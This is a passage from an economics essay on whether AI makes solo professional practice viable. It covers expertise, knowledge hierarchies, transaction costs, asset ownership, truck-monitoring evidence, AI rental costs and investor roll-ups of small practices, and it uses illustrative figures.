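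Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give a reason to doubt that people will keep the tasks they do best. In their model, AI can carry out neighbouring steps as one chain. It may then be cheapest to include a step that a person does better, so that nobody has to take over halfway and hand the work back. They found that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps next to it. The engineer would therefore be more likely to lose a calculation between two automated steps than a site visit at the start of the job.

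### What happens to the value of expertise

The focus mechanism can make the remaining tasks more valuable, but an independent's income also depends on how many other people can do them. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, divide the tasks in each occupation into expert ones, which require specialised knowledge and training, and inexpert ones, which most workers could do. When a machine takes over the inexpert tasks, fewer people qualify for the remaining work and their pay tends to rise. Pay tends to fall when the machine takes over the expert tasks, because more people can then do the job.

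The main example compares two kinds of American clerk over about forty years. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Scanners and stock systems took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had been the skilled part of the job, and left them the counting and stacking. Their wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%.

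Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When an occupation's tasks came to require one standard deviation more expertise, wages rose by 18%. They measured expertise indirectly, by how specialised the vocabulary in job descriptions was, and their data end before generative AI. Still, the example of the clerks shows that when two occupations lose the same amount of routine work to computers, pay can rise in one and fall in the other.

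Besides making repairs, a plumber diagnoses problems, estimates costs, orders supplies and schedules appointments. If AI does the ordering and scheduling, the plumber spends more of the day on skilled work, and their training is worth at least as much as before. If AI does the diagnosis, people with less training can do more of the job and will compete for it.

For the invented engineer, likewise, AI that replaces support staff saves money without making engineers any less scarce. Replacing the soil specialist with AI is a more impressive substitution for a colleague, but it also lets every other engineer take on clay sites, which pushes the price down towards $140.

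AI may also change how people become experts. Autor and Thompson argue that AI takes over routine coding from senior software engineers and leaves them design and hard problems. For juniors, routine coding was the expert part of the job and their way into the profession. A firm that no longer needs juniors for this work has less reason to train them, but firms cannot all rely on hiring people trained elsewhere. This affects independent practice because many independents learned their skills as employees of firms. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, residencies and similar arrangements to fill the gap if the need is great enough. Some of these are unpaid and others charge the trainee, so future independents might have to pay for training that today comes with a salary.

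## Whether AI removes the need for managers

In the invented engineering firm, management costs $20 of every $180 that a customer pays. Part of that money pays for coordination, and the rest pays for senior engineers to help juniors with problems, which takes up much of their week. AI could be good at scheduling but bad at solving a problem with an unusual foundation, or the reverse, so the two kinds of management need separate tests.

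### Coordinating several people

Much of what managers do is necessary only because a firm has many people in it. An electrician who replaces a fuse box alone has no colleagues to coordinate, so jobs that one person can finish create almost no need for a manager, even without AI. The remaining work is mostly office work, and AI agents can do much of it. Jobs that need several people are a harder case.

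Suppose a client is refitting an office and needs six trades. The client could hire six independents or a building company that employs people in all six trades. The table gives invented figures for what the client would spend on finding, contracting with and supervising the independents, and for what the company would spend on organising its own staff.

| | Six independents | Building company | Company's advantage |
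|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $6,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Both costs fall by 80% | $1,200 | $800 | $400 |
| Independents' cost falls by 90%, company's by 80% | $600 | $800 | –$200 |
| Independents' cost falls by 50%, company's by 80% | $3,000 | $800 | $2,200 |

Coase's theory allows all of these outcomes. Even equal percentage cuts help the independents somewhat, because they can overcome a $400 disadvantage more easily than a $2,000 one, for instance by doing better work.

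There are good reasons to expect AI agents to greatly reduce the cost of using the market. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, points out that agents might do most of the work behind transaction costs very cheaply. To get a sink fixed, for example, an agent could diagnose the fault, find the parts, choose a tradesperson and book the visit. It could also collect many quotes at once and bargain for months, because its time costs so little. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant changes in what firms make and what they buy, but don't predict whether firms will buy more or less.

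They also describe two ways in which the savings could shrink. The first is congestion. AI lets jobseekers send huge numbers of tailored applications, and employers then struggle to pick the right person. The same could happen to tradespeople. If each householder's agent asks forty electricians for a quote instead of three, an electrician's chance of winning any one job falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 40. The electrician's own agent can write the quotes, but somebody may still have to inspect the wiring. The second is that sellers may make their prices harder to compare once buyers have better tools for comparing them. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, although many economists had expected it to eliminate them.

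An agent also has to know what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer cares about dozens of things, and small errors in describing them can add up. Refitting an office is more like buying a house. A client who can't say in advance how the meeting rooms should work needs someone to keep asking, and to notice when the electrician and the plumber have planned around different walls.

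Some coordination depends on authority as well as information. Suppose an electrician finds damp behind a wall and needs two more days, so the plasterer can't start on Thursday. A building company can send its plasterer to another site, but an independent plasterer may have promised the following week to someone else and may want payment for the lost days. An AI agent can propose a new schedule within seconds, but the plasterer can refuse it. Fast renegotiation therefore replaces only part of what an employment contract provides. It doesn't replace the authority to reassign workers, which matters most on jobs with many surprises.

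Larger firms may also get their savings first. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives. More than half of the firms had already invested in AI, though many smaller ones were only beginning to. A survey of corporate executives would mostly miss solo businesses, so we can infer little about them from these results.

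### Answering hard questions

Managers also contribute knowledge. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, explains why firms might put their most knowledgeable people above everyone else. Training every worker to handle every problem would be wasteful, since most problems are common and easy. Working out who can solve a given problem also takes effort. So workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the rest up to specialised experts, an arrangement economists call a knowledge hierarchy.

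The number of workers that one expert can serve, the span of control, follows from two quantities. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple version of the model in which each worker attempts one problem per period and solves a share z of them alone. Each question takes up h units of the expert's time, where one unit is a whole period. A worker therefore brings the expert 1 – z questions per period, which take h(1 – z) of the expert's time, and an expert with one unit of time can serve

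n = 1 / (h(1 – z))

workers. If a question takes a quarter of a period (h = 0.25) and workers solve 80% of problems alone, the expert can serve 20 workers. An AI tool that helps workers solve 95% alone raises the number to 80. A different tool, which halves the time per question to 0.125 by summarising each problem for the expert, raises the number from 20 to 40. Both tools make the expert's firm larger.

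Once workers know enough, though, the expert isn't worth paying. Suppose each worker attempts one job a day, and a job is worth $1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The expert can solve 98% of problems and costs $1,200 a day. At h = 0.25, each question takes a quarter of the expert's day, which costs $300.

| Share workers solve alone | Workers per expert | Expert's contribution per job | Expert's cost per job |
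|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | $180 | $60 |
| 95% | 80 | $30 | $15 |
| 97% | 133 | $10 | $9 |
| 98% | 200 | $0 | $6 |

The expert is worth having until AI enables workers to solve about 97% of problems alone. By then, the firm has grown from 20 workers to more than 130. So a firm can grow even if AI will eventually make its expert unnecessary. If the AI also raises the expert's success rate to 99%, the expert is worth consulting until workers solve nearly 99% of problems alone.

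The arithmetic assumes that workers always know when they have failed. An engineer who accepts a wrong answer from an AI model doesn't take the problem to anyone. The apparent rise in z then includes some unnoticed failures, and the engineer may stop consulting an expert too early.

### Experts who aren't employers

An engineer who needs an expert's help doesn't necessarily need a manager. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) shows that the same pattern of who helps whom, with the same earnings, can arise in firms or in markets for consulting and referrals. Someone working alone can pay an expert by the question or refer hard jobs to one, as a family doctor refers a patient who needs surgery.

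Independents pay a transaction cost for expert help that firms avoid. Suppose finding and briefing an outside expert adds $200 to the $300 that each question costs inside a firm. An independent who solves 80% of problems alone then pays an average of $100 per job for expert help, compared with $60 in the firm. If AI raises the share to 95%, the independent pays $25 and the firm $15. The gap shrinks from $40 a job to $10 because the independent asks fewer questions. The same improvement that lets an expert serve 80 employees therefore also reduces the cost disadvantage of working outside the expert's firm. An AI agent that finds and briefs the expert would narrow the gap further.

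Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, used data on the earnings and organisation of American lawyers to estimate that hierarchical production raises the industry's output by at least 30%. If that is right, the same lawyers would produce at least 23% less without it. The estimate depends on the model of knowledge hierarchies they fitted to the data, and it predates generative AI. It still gives an idea of how much output lawyers would have to make up through AI, outside consultants or referrals if they stopped working under more expert colleagues.

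### More autonomy without leaving the firm

Earlier office technology provides evidence on both quantities in the formula. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes tools that give people information from tools that help them communicate. Information tools let workers solve more problems themselves, which should give them more autonomy, while communication tools make it easier to ask for help, so workers should leave more decisions to the people above them.

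Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. The information tools were planning software, which gives plant managers data from across the business, and computer-assisted design and manufacturing for production workers. People with better information tools had more autonomy, and spans of control were wider. Communication tools such as data networks were associated with less autonomy for both workers and plant managers. The results also held when the researchers used differences in telephone and data costs that came from national regulation, a check on the possibility that firms that already centralise decisions simply buy more networks.

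AI belongs in both categories. An engineer who asks an AI model about clay gets information and may not need to call a senior colleague. A head office that uses AI to condense every site report into a page can follow many more sites, and may start making decisions that site managers used to make. The same company could use AI in both ways.

Both results concern changes within firms, not people leaving them. The workers with better information gained autonomy as employees, and a wider span of control means fewer managers for the same number of workers. A company can cut half its managers and still be the one selling what its staff produce. Reports of flatter companies are therefore weak evidence for independent practice, even when AI has replaced the managers.

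### When AI is the worker

So far AI has helped people do their own jobs. An AI agent can also take the place of a worker or an expert, and Ide and Talamàs built their model to study this. Each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that the person can solve alone. AI agents have a fixed level of knowledge too, and anyone can rent them. "Solvers" are the experts in the earlier examples. This allows five kinds of firm:

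- one person working without help;
- one AI agent working without help;
- human workers with a human solver;
- human workers with an AI solver;
- AI workers with a human solver.

Nobody combines AI workers with an AI solver, because the solver would know nothing that the workers didn't.

Before AI, whether anyone works alone in this model depends on h, the time it takes to help with a question. In an example where people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, nobody works alone if h is below 0.75. Above that level, people with mid-level knowledge do, because they know enough that help isn't worth its price but not enough to make a living by helping others. A technology that only lowers h works against independents, because the best solvers can then serve larger teams.

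Ide and Talamàs compare autonomous AI, which can do a job from start to finish or give advice, with non-autonomous AI, which can only advise. They expect most real systems to fall between these extremes, like Harvey, a legal AI tool that automates document review but can't argue a case in court. In software, the agents of late 2026 that finish a day's programming unsupervised are close to the autonomous extreme, but for a plumber AI is still mostly an adviser.

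The next table shows where people end up when h = 0.5. The shares come from solving the model's equations with values from Ide and Talamàs's illustrations, so they describe the model and are not forecasts.

| Share of people | No AI | Autonomous AI, knowledge 0.425 | Autonomous AI, knowledge 0.85 | Advice-only AI, knowledge 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with a human solver | 76% | 43% | 50% | 25% |
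| Workers with an AI solver | 0% | 0% | 35% | 73% |
| Solvers for human workers | 24% | 17% | 10% | 2% |
| Solvers for AI workers | 0% | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Working without any help | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

With the weaker autonomous AI, 41% of people have no human colleague. Most of them are solvers who direct AI workers, which is roughly what forecasters of the one-person company have in mind. These solvers have the most knowledge, above about 0.70.

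The other 11% work entirely alone. They know slightly more than the AI, with knowledge between 0.425 and 0.53. Before AI, they were workers in firms, where better-informed solvers helped them. Those solvers now rent AI workers instead, and these people don't know enough to be good solvers themselves. They earn between 17% and 26% less than they did in a firm. In this case AI has pushed people out of firms by making them less valuable there, although a count of businesses would show a boom in self-employment.

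In this model, weaker autonomous AI turns some workers into solvers, but stronger AI does the reverse. At a knowledge level of 0.85, AI agents are good enough to advise people, and 35% of people get all their help from one. Nobody works without help any more. The share of people who are solvers falls from 24% before AI to 15%, because AI now competes with the less expert solvers.

In the model, the people with an AI solver are employees of a firm that rents the AI. But the firm has no fixed costs and its workers never deal with one another, so each worker could just as well rent the AI and sell the work directly, much as in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's consulting markets. The model therefore predicts who will get help from AI, but not whether they will have an employer.

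### Who gains from which kind of AI

The same example gives the income of people with different levels of knowledge, in units of the value of one solved problem.

| Person's knowledge | No AI | Autonomous AI, 0.425 | Autonomous AI, 0.85 | Advice-only AI, 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

People with less knowledge do far better with advice-only AI than with autonomous AI. An autonomous agent can earn money by itself, so anyone who wants its advice has to pay what it would have earned. An agent that can only advise can't earn money that way, and when computing power is plentiful its advice is almost free. A person with a knowledge of 0.2 can then solve 85% of problems and keep all the income. The most knowledgeable person does worse, because AI now competes with human advisers and can't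 do routine work for them. Ide and Talamàs show that the most knowledgeable always earn more with autonomous AI than with advice-only AI, and the least knowledgeable always earn less.

The best technology for an ordinary independent worker is therefore one that gives very good advice but can't do the job itself. Plumbers are closer to that situation than programmers are. But Ide and Talamàs hold the value of a solved problem constant, so their figures leave out the likely fall in price when AI gives every competitor the same help.

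Autonomous AI also changes the size of firms, and the direction depends on how much the AI knows. Ide and Talamàs simulated an economy of 100 million people with the same even spread of knowledge. Before AI, it had 23.6 million firms. The weaker AI raised the number to 46.7 million, eliminating the largest firms and creating many small, unproductive ones. The stronger AI raised it to only 29.3 million, eliminating the smallest firms and making the largest ones larger. Size here means output, since the largest firms then consist of one person and a group of AI workers.

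Ide and Talamàs cite some early evidence that companies have treated AI as a weak autonomous worker. After ChatGPT appeared, job postings for low-knowledge office work fell, while those for executives and other high-knowledge roles rose. That is the opposite of what we would expect if AI removed the need for managers, although other things also affected hiring in those years. In studies of investment banks, junior analysts see less of the senior partners because the partners now give routine work to AI. In the model too, the workers who remain in firms lose access to the best solvers when AI is weak.

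The model leaves out coordination. A solver answers questions and never has to schedule six trades to work in an office in the right order. Ide and Talamàs also note that the model doesn't explain where work comes from, so every independent in it has as many customers as they want. And it assumes that AI agents remain scarce relative to the useful things they could do. In an early version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs dropped that assumption and found that AI then did all the routine work, leaving people only the problems it couldn't solve. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs leave open the question of how firms would look if AI surpassed experts in every field.

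While AI agents stay scarce, renting them is expensive for a one-person company. With AI workers at a knowledge level of 0.85, the most knowledgeable person in the example directs about 13 of them and produces 13.3 units of output, more than any firm produced before AI. Renting them costs 11.3 units, so the owner keeps 2. With the weaker AI workers, the same person produces 3.5 units and pays 1.5 in rent, so the better AI nearly quadruples output but leaves the owner's income at 2.

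## Whether AI removes the need for capital

Someone who rents AI agents needs little money to start a business but does not own the assets that the work depends on. The rent can take most of what the business earns, as it did for the most knowledgeable person in Ide and Talamàs's example.

AI probably reduces the money needed to start a business, at least for office work. With an AI subscription, a new engineering consultancy has fewer salaries to cover before its first customers pay. This fits the startup experiment, in which founders who had learned where to use AI wanted less outside investment. But an electrician who works alone has no staff salaries to save on and still has to buy a van and test instruments.

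Ownership is a separate question from how much capital a practice needs. Suppose an accountant pays $100 a month for AI tools and gets every customer through a national network, which keeps the client list. The accountant needed almost no capital, but would have no clients after leaving the network.

### Why ownership matters

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, treat ownership of an asset as the right to decide how to use it in situations that contracts leave out. Economists call this right residual control. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, the book sells well, and the publisher wants more. If the contract doesn't mention a second print run, whoever owns the press decides whether there will be one.

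The printer and the publisher will probably agree on a second run, since both can profit from it, but a printer who owns the press can hold out for a larger share. People who expect to lose much of a gain in later bargaining have less reason to work for it. Owning an asset therefore gives the owner more reason to invest and the other side less. Investment here includes effort and learning as well as money. It is usually better for the side whose investment matters more to own the asset.

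Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, illustrated this with a yacht. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. Splitting the gain three ways would give the chef 80, less than the 100 spent, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef and the tycoon split the gain. The chef then gets 120, which is enough to justify learning the cuisine.

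The chef also gets 120 if the tycoon owns the yacht, so a worker can have a good reason to invest without owning anything. Suppose the skipper can also add 240 by spending 100 on learning the history of the local islands. The tycoon is then the best owner, because the chef and the skipper will both invest, whereas if either of them owned the yacht, the other would not. Hart and Moore also show that assets that are useless without each other, such as the yacht's galley and its hull, should have the same owner. An engineer would gain little from owning years of site records if another company owned the only software that could read them.

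Client lists are a more ordinary example. Some American insurance agents own their client lists and can move their clients to another insurer. Others sell for a company that owns the list, and they lose the clients if they leave. Careful service makes a client more likely to renew, so a sensible contract pays the agent well for renewals. But if the company owns the list and raises its prices in the agent's region, clients leave and the agent loses the reward for work already done. An agent who owns the list can move those clients elsewhere. However, the company gains less from advertising if agents own the list, because they can take the new clients to a competitor.

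Grossman and Hart therefore predicted that agents would own the client list where renewals depend heavily on their work. Property and casualty policies, such as fire and car insurance, come up for renewal often, and agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of the premiums. In life insurance, where customers switch less, the figure was about 12%. This fits the theory, although the two kinds of insurance differ in other ways. For an independent accountant or engineer, the client list is probably worth more than any equipment, and cheaper AI doesn't change who owns that list.

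Other economists have found weaknesses in the theory. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, argued that, taken literally, the theory can explain why individuals own assets but not why firms do, yet firms own nearly all the assets they use. Schmitz, in *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach*, found that the central conclusions can fail if people may also slack off after investing. One side's ownership can then strengthen the other side's incentive, so a practitioner who owns more will not always invest more.

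### Joint direction or separate ownership

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies this theory to a future in which AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. Its model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. Managers who own their cafés resemble independent practitioners, although they still deal with headquarters, as franchisees do.

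The result depends on two numbers. The first, λ (lambda), measures the gain from joint direction. If λ is 2, a manager's extra effort adds twice as much value when headquarters directs both cafés together as when it works with only one. If λ is 1, joint direction adds nothing. The second, α (alpha), is the share of the effort's value, from 0 to 1, that the manager could realise alone, with the café but without headquarters.

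The parties divide the income by the Shapley value, a rule that gives each party its average contribution over every order in which they could join the business. Three parties can join in six orders. In three of these, a given manager joins before headquarters and contributes only what one person can produce alone. In one, the manager joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other two, the manager joins last, and the manager's contribution is the same whoever owns the cafés.

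Suppose a manager's extra effort is worth $60 with headquarters and one café. Leaving out the part that is always the same, a manager who owns the café gets 60/6 + 60α/2, or $10 + $30α, for the effort. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager can produce nothing alone but shares in the gain from joint direction, and gets 60λ/6, or $10λ. The manager therefore has a stronger incentive under central ownership when

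λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters' own incentive is always at least as strong when it owns the cafés. So when λ exceeds 1 + 3α, central ownership gives everyone more reason to invest and produces more. The table shows two cases in which joint direction doubles the value of effort.

| α | λ must exceed | Manager's reward as owner | Manager's reward if headquarters owns, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | $16 | $20 |
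| 0.5 | 2.5 | $25 | $20 |

A manager who can realise only a fifth of the value alone does better under central ownership, while one who can realise half does better as an owner. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, for central ownership to be better overall. Even in the second case, central ownership could be better if headquarters would invest enough more as the owner, for instance in advertising or software. So a λ below 2.5 isn't enough to conclude that the manager should own the café.

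In these terms, the premise about capital is that AI raises α. If AI does the bookkeeping, answers the phone and forecasts demand, a practitioner can realise more of the value alone. A rise in α from 0.2 to 0.5 would take a chain with a λ of 2 below the threshold. But AI could also raise λ, for example by helping headquarters move staff and stock between sites every hour. If λ rose from 2 to 3 over the same period, the chain would still be above the threshold.

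### Knowledge that stays with the practitioner

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, and that nobody can pass it all to a central planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add this to their model by assuming that a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. If the manager can't transfer that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning the café without its manager, so ownership by headquarters no longer improves anyone's incentives. A manager who owns the café still has something to fall back on if talks with headquarters fail. Local ownership is then better for any values of λ and α, as long as the manager can produce something alone.

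An electrician who has spent twenty years working on the old houses of one district has knowledge of this kind, such as where earlier builders hid the junction boxes. If a company collected photographs and notes from every job and used AI to turn them into advice, it could send a newcomer to the same houses. In the model, once AI has recorded the knowledge, headquarters can acquire it along with the equipment, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

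Companies took decisions away from local managers long before AI language models existed. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, which cookies it should bake and when it should hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote its co-founder, Debbi Fields, as saying that a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it.

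AI can also help headquarters keep track of more sites. In an extended model with N similar managers, where headquarters can process information about only K sites, the sufficient condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N – 1)).

With ten sites and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed 6.2 if headquarters can handle two sites, but only 1.24 if it can handle all ten. A company whose joint direction makes effort 50% more valuable has a λ of 1.5, which is well above the second threshold but far below the first.

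Brynjolfsson and Hitzig grant that several forces work against centralisation. People still have better dexterity and social perception than machines, and they cope better with rare cases with little data. Local decisions can be faster and more reliable because they avoid communication delays, even if AI makes them, and they may also be better in turbulent periods. Competition law, privacy rules and professional licences can prevent centralisation, and people may want a human therapist or judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the human advantages to shrink as AI improves. Those advantages should last longest in work like plumbing, because a photograph doesn't record how a corroded pipe feels under a wrench.

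They also accept that knowledge can flow from headquarters to the practitioner. Goldfarb made this his main objection in a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. In many franchises, he argued, headquarters has the hard-to-copy knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while the local staff follow a manual. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb also pointed out that Amazon's marketplace and Shopify coordinate many small sellers without owning their businesses. Neither side has measured λ or α for any profession, so the disagreement is about which force will be larger.

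### Truck drivers and on-board computers

The evidence is better on what happens when technology makes workers easier to monitor. Baker and Hubbard, in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), studied whether American truck drivers owned the trucks they drove. Many of the owners took loads from a trucking company's dispatcher, so they were not fully independent practitioners, though they owned the main asset.

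Drivers who own their trucks pay for the wear, which gives them a reason to drive at a steady, moderate speed. A company driver might go fast and then take a long break, and the company traditionally had little way of knowing. But an owner can refuse a load. Dispatchers often arrange the return load when the truck is already far from home, and a driver who can leave with the truck has a strong bargaining position. A company deciding whether to own its trucks therefore had to weigh careless driving against costly bargaining.

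On-board computers changed that choice. The simpler kind cost about $500 and recorded speed, acceleration and fuel use. A more expensive kind also sent the truck's location to the dispatcher and carried short messages. Companies could check how their employees drove, but the computers did not stop an owner from refusing a load. Baker and Hubbard therefore expected fewer drivers to own their trucks.

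The data come from the Census Bureau's truck surveys and cover 19,308 tractor-trailers for 1987 and 35,204 for 1992. Over those five years, the share of trucks with on-board computers rose from almost zero to about 20%.

| Usual distance from base | Driver-owned, 1987 | Driver-owned, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50–200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |
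| All trucks | 14.6% | 10.1% |

These figures don't show that the computers caused the fall, since companies may have put them in trucks that no driver would have owned anyway. Baker and Hubbard therefore sorted the trucks by state, cargo, trailer and distance into narrow groups, such as California trucks hauling food long distances in refrigerated trailers, and compared the change in ownership within each group with the spread of computers in it. Their main estimates use the 426 groups that had both driver-owned and company-owned trucks in both years. Driver ownership fell most in the groups where computers spread most, and the relationship was strongest for long journeys, on which a driver can gain more time by speeding.

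The main estimate implies that the computers reduced the share of driver-owned trucks by about 1.1 percentage points, a quarter of the total fall of 4.5 points. Baker and Hubbard also estimated the effect from differences between types of cargo. Companies that carry petroleum or chemicals, for example, have reasons to install computers that have nothing to do with who owns the truck. This estimate was 2.3 points, half the total fall.

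That range of a quarter to a half depends on the statistical method. When Baker and Hubbard used a simpler linear model on all 3,676 groups, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They attribute this to the many groups that had no driver-owners in either year, where the share could not fall further. Fuel data give some support to the idea that monitoring changes less for owners because they already have a reason to drive carefully. On long journeys, company trucks with the simpler recorders got 0.29 more miles per gallon than company trucks without computers, while the gain for driver-owned trucks was only 0.13, although this difference was only marginally significant.

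A companion study, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), looked at whether companies with goods to move used their own trucks or hired a trucking company. On-board computers had opposing effects on this choice, because their monitoring features pushed work towards the companies' own trucks while the features that helped with scheduling pushed it towards hired ones.

Baker and Hubbard suggested that better monitoring could also reduce independent contracting in the construction trades, law and medicine. AI makes this more plausible for trades in which a company couldn't previously afford to inspect every job. If software can check photographs of each new fuse box, a company has less need for an independent electrician who works carefully because their own business is at stake. It can send an employee instead, even if the independent electrician's work is as good as ever.

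### Renting from an AI supplier

Unlike a truck driver, who could buy the truck, a practitioner who uses a leading AI model usually rents it, and the supplier keeps residual control. The supplier can raise the price, restrict access or retire a model that the practitioner has spent months learning to use. If nobody else offered a comparable model, the supplier could demand part of the gain from the practitioner's new skill, as the skipper who owned the yacht could with the chef.

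AI suppliers don't negotiate with individual plumbers, so the practical danger is a general price rise or the loss of a particular model. Goldfarb argues that competition between several models would limit the suppliers' power, and that open models would limit it further. Practitioners can protect themselves by keeping their records and templates in a form that works with any model. Running an open model on their own computers would give them even more control, but they would have to buy some of the equipment that renting spares them from buying.

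The price matters most to people who use AI heavily. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an extreme example, an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. One researcher, who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, worked with the model Claude Mythos Preview and found a way to halve HAWK's effective key size. The work took about 60 hours, and the computing cost about $100,000.

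That comes to nearly $1,700 an hour, more than nine times what the hypothetical engineer charges. The engineer takes in $270,000 a year, so one such project would use up 37% of it. Help with an ordinary report needs far less computing, and $100,000 is cheap compared with a research team's annual salaries. AI could therefore let one person attempt work that used to require a group, if that person can afford to lose the money when a project fails.

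Suppose an attempt costs $100,000 and has a one in four chance of earning $500,000. It returns $125,000 on average, so it is a good investment. But someone who had only $100,000 would have a three in four chance of losing all of it. A company that paid for twenty independent attempts would have only about a 1 in 300 chance that all of them failed. A practitioner could ask investors to share the risk, but they would want part of the income and perhaps some control.

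Even $100,000 might not have been enough. The HAWK researcher worked for the company that owned the model. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) described the model as still unreleased the day after Anthropic published the attack, so an independent cryptographer could not simply have bought the same help.

Checking the result can cost money too, because someone has to pay for the researchers' time. In a second project, which also used about $100,000 of computing, the model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. It did this in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because the researcher could run it and see whether it worked.

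### Investors who buy small practices

Some investors are betting that AI will make it more profitable to combine small practices than to leave them independent. They buy many businesses of the same kind and run them on shared AI systems, a strategy known as an AI roll-up. Reuters' *Thrive-backed accounting firm Crete to spend $500 million in AI roll-up* (2025) reported that Crete Professionals Alliance planned to spend more than $500 million over two years buying American accounting firms and to give them tools built on OpenAI's technology. According to the story, the goal was to improve service and free accountants to build client relationships, not to replace them.

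Crete's backer, the venture capital company Thrive Capital, has also set up Thrive Holdings to buy and run service businesses. Hornstein's *SoftBank, Altimeter, D1 to Invest in Thrive Holdings' $2 Billion Financing* reported that Thrive Holdings was raising about $2 billion. It has put $100 million into Shield Technology Partners, which buys stakes in small and medium-sized IT businesses and uses AI to resolve customers' support requests, according to Bloomberg's *Thrive Holdings Makes a $100 Million Bet on AI for IT Help* (2026). Mascarenhas's *Venture Capital's Latest Strategy* reports similar investments in call centres and property management, and Newcomer's *Inside the VC Roll-up Craze That Has Taken Silicon Valley by Storm* reports others in insurance and law.

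According to Capital and Clarity's newsletter *The General Catalyst Behind $1.5 Billion of AI Roll-Ups*, the investment company General Catalyst looks for businesses in which AI agents could automate 30% to 70% of the work. It hopes to raise their operating profit from 5–10% of sales to 30–40%. Suppose an accounting practice has annual sales of $1 million and an operating profit of 8%. Raising that to 35% would increase its annual profit from $80,000 to $350,000. If an investor bought the practice for five times its current profit, or $400,000, the extra $270,000 a year would repay the purchase price in about 18 months.

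But an owner who could reach 35% alone, with tools anyone can rent, would have no reason to sell for $400,000. So the investor must offer something a single practice can't get, such as software whose cost a hundred practices share, or engineers to adapt it. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, the investor is betting that λ is high. The investor also assumes that rival accountants won't use AI to cut their fees.

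Bloomberg's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025) reported that OpenAI was taking a stake in Thrive Holdings and planned to place its own teams inside the companies Thrive owns, starting with accounting and IT services. An independent accountant who pays for ChatGPT is therefore buying from a part-owner of competing firms. Those firms get help from OpenAI's staff, which a solo accountant would find hard to match, though the stake doesn't mean they also get better prices or earlier access to its models.

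The Next Web's *Josh Kushner raised $2bn to buy the companies AI is coming for* cites a warning that shared AI won't replace field work, local judgement or professional sign-off. Those limits would matter especially to an investor who bought home-repair businesses. One AI system could do the office work for fifty plumbers, but the investor would still need all fifty, so the possible saving is a much smaller share of costs than in an accounting practice.

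These purchases also have causes other than AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite figures showing that the share of American private-equity buyouts that added to a company the investor already owned rose from 43% in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020, in businesses as varied as optometry and car washes. Thomson Reuters' *How accounting firm UHY is building a Big Four rival* links the growing scale of accounting firms to the rising cost of technology and skilled staff. Technology is evidently still expensive for some firms, even though AI subscriptions are cheap.

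When a solo accountant sells to one of these groups and stays on as an employee, the work moves into a firm, though clients may still see the same person. The announced sums can't show how often this happens, because they are mostly plans and many of the businesses already have employees. An accountant who sells usually gives up the client list too and, like the insurance agent whose company owns the list, has less reason to put extra work into keeping clients unless the new owner finds a way to pay for it.

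## Whether customers will buy from one person

An accountant who refuses an investor's offer keeps the client list but still has to win new clients, most of whom can't tell good accounts from bad. Customers have the same problem judging the wiring behind a wall or the calculations for a beam. They may learn only years later, if at all, whether the work was sound, so they choose partly by visible signs of quality, such as a firm's name.

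### What a name is worth

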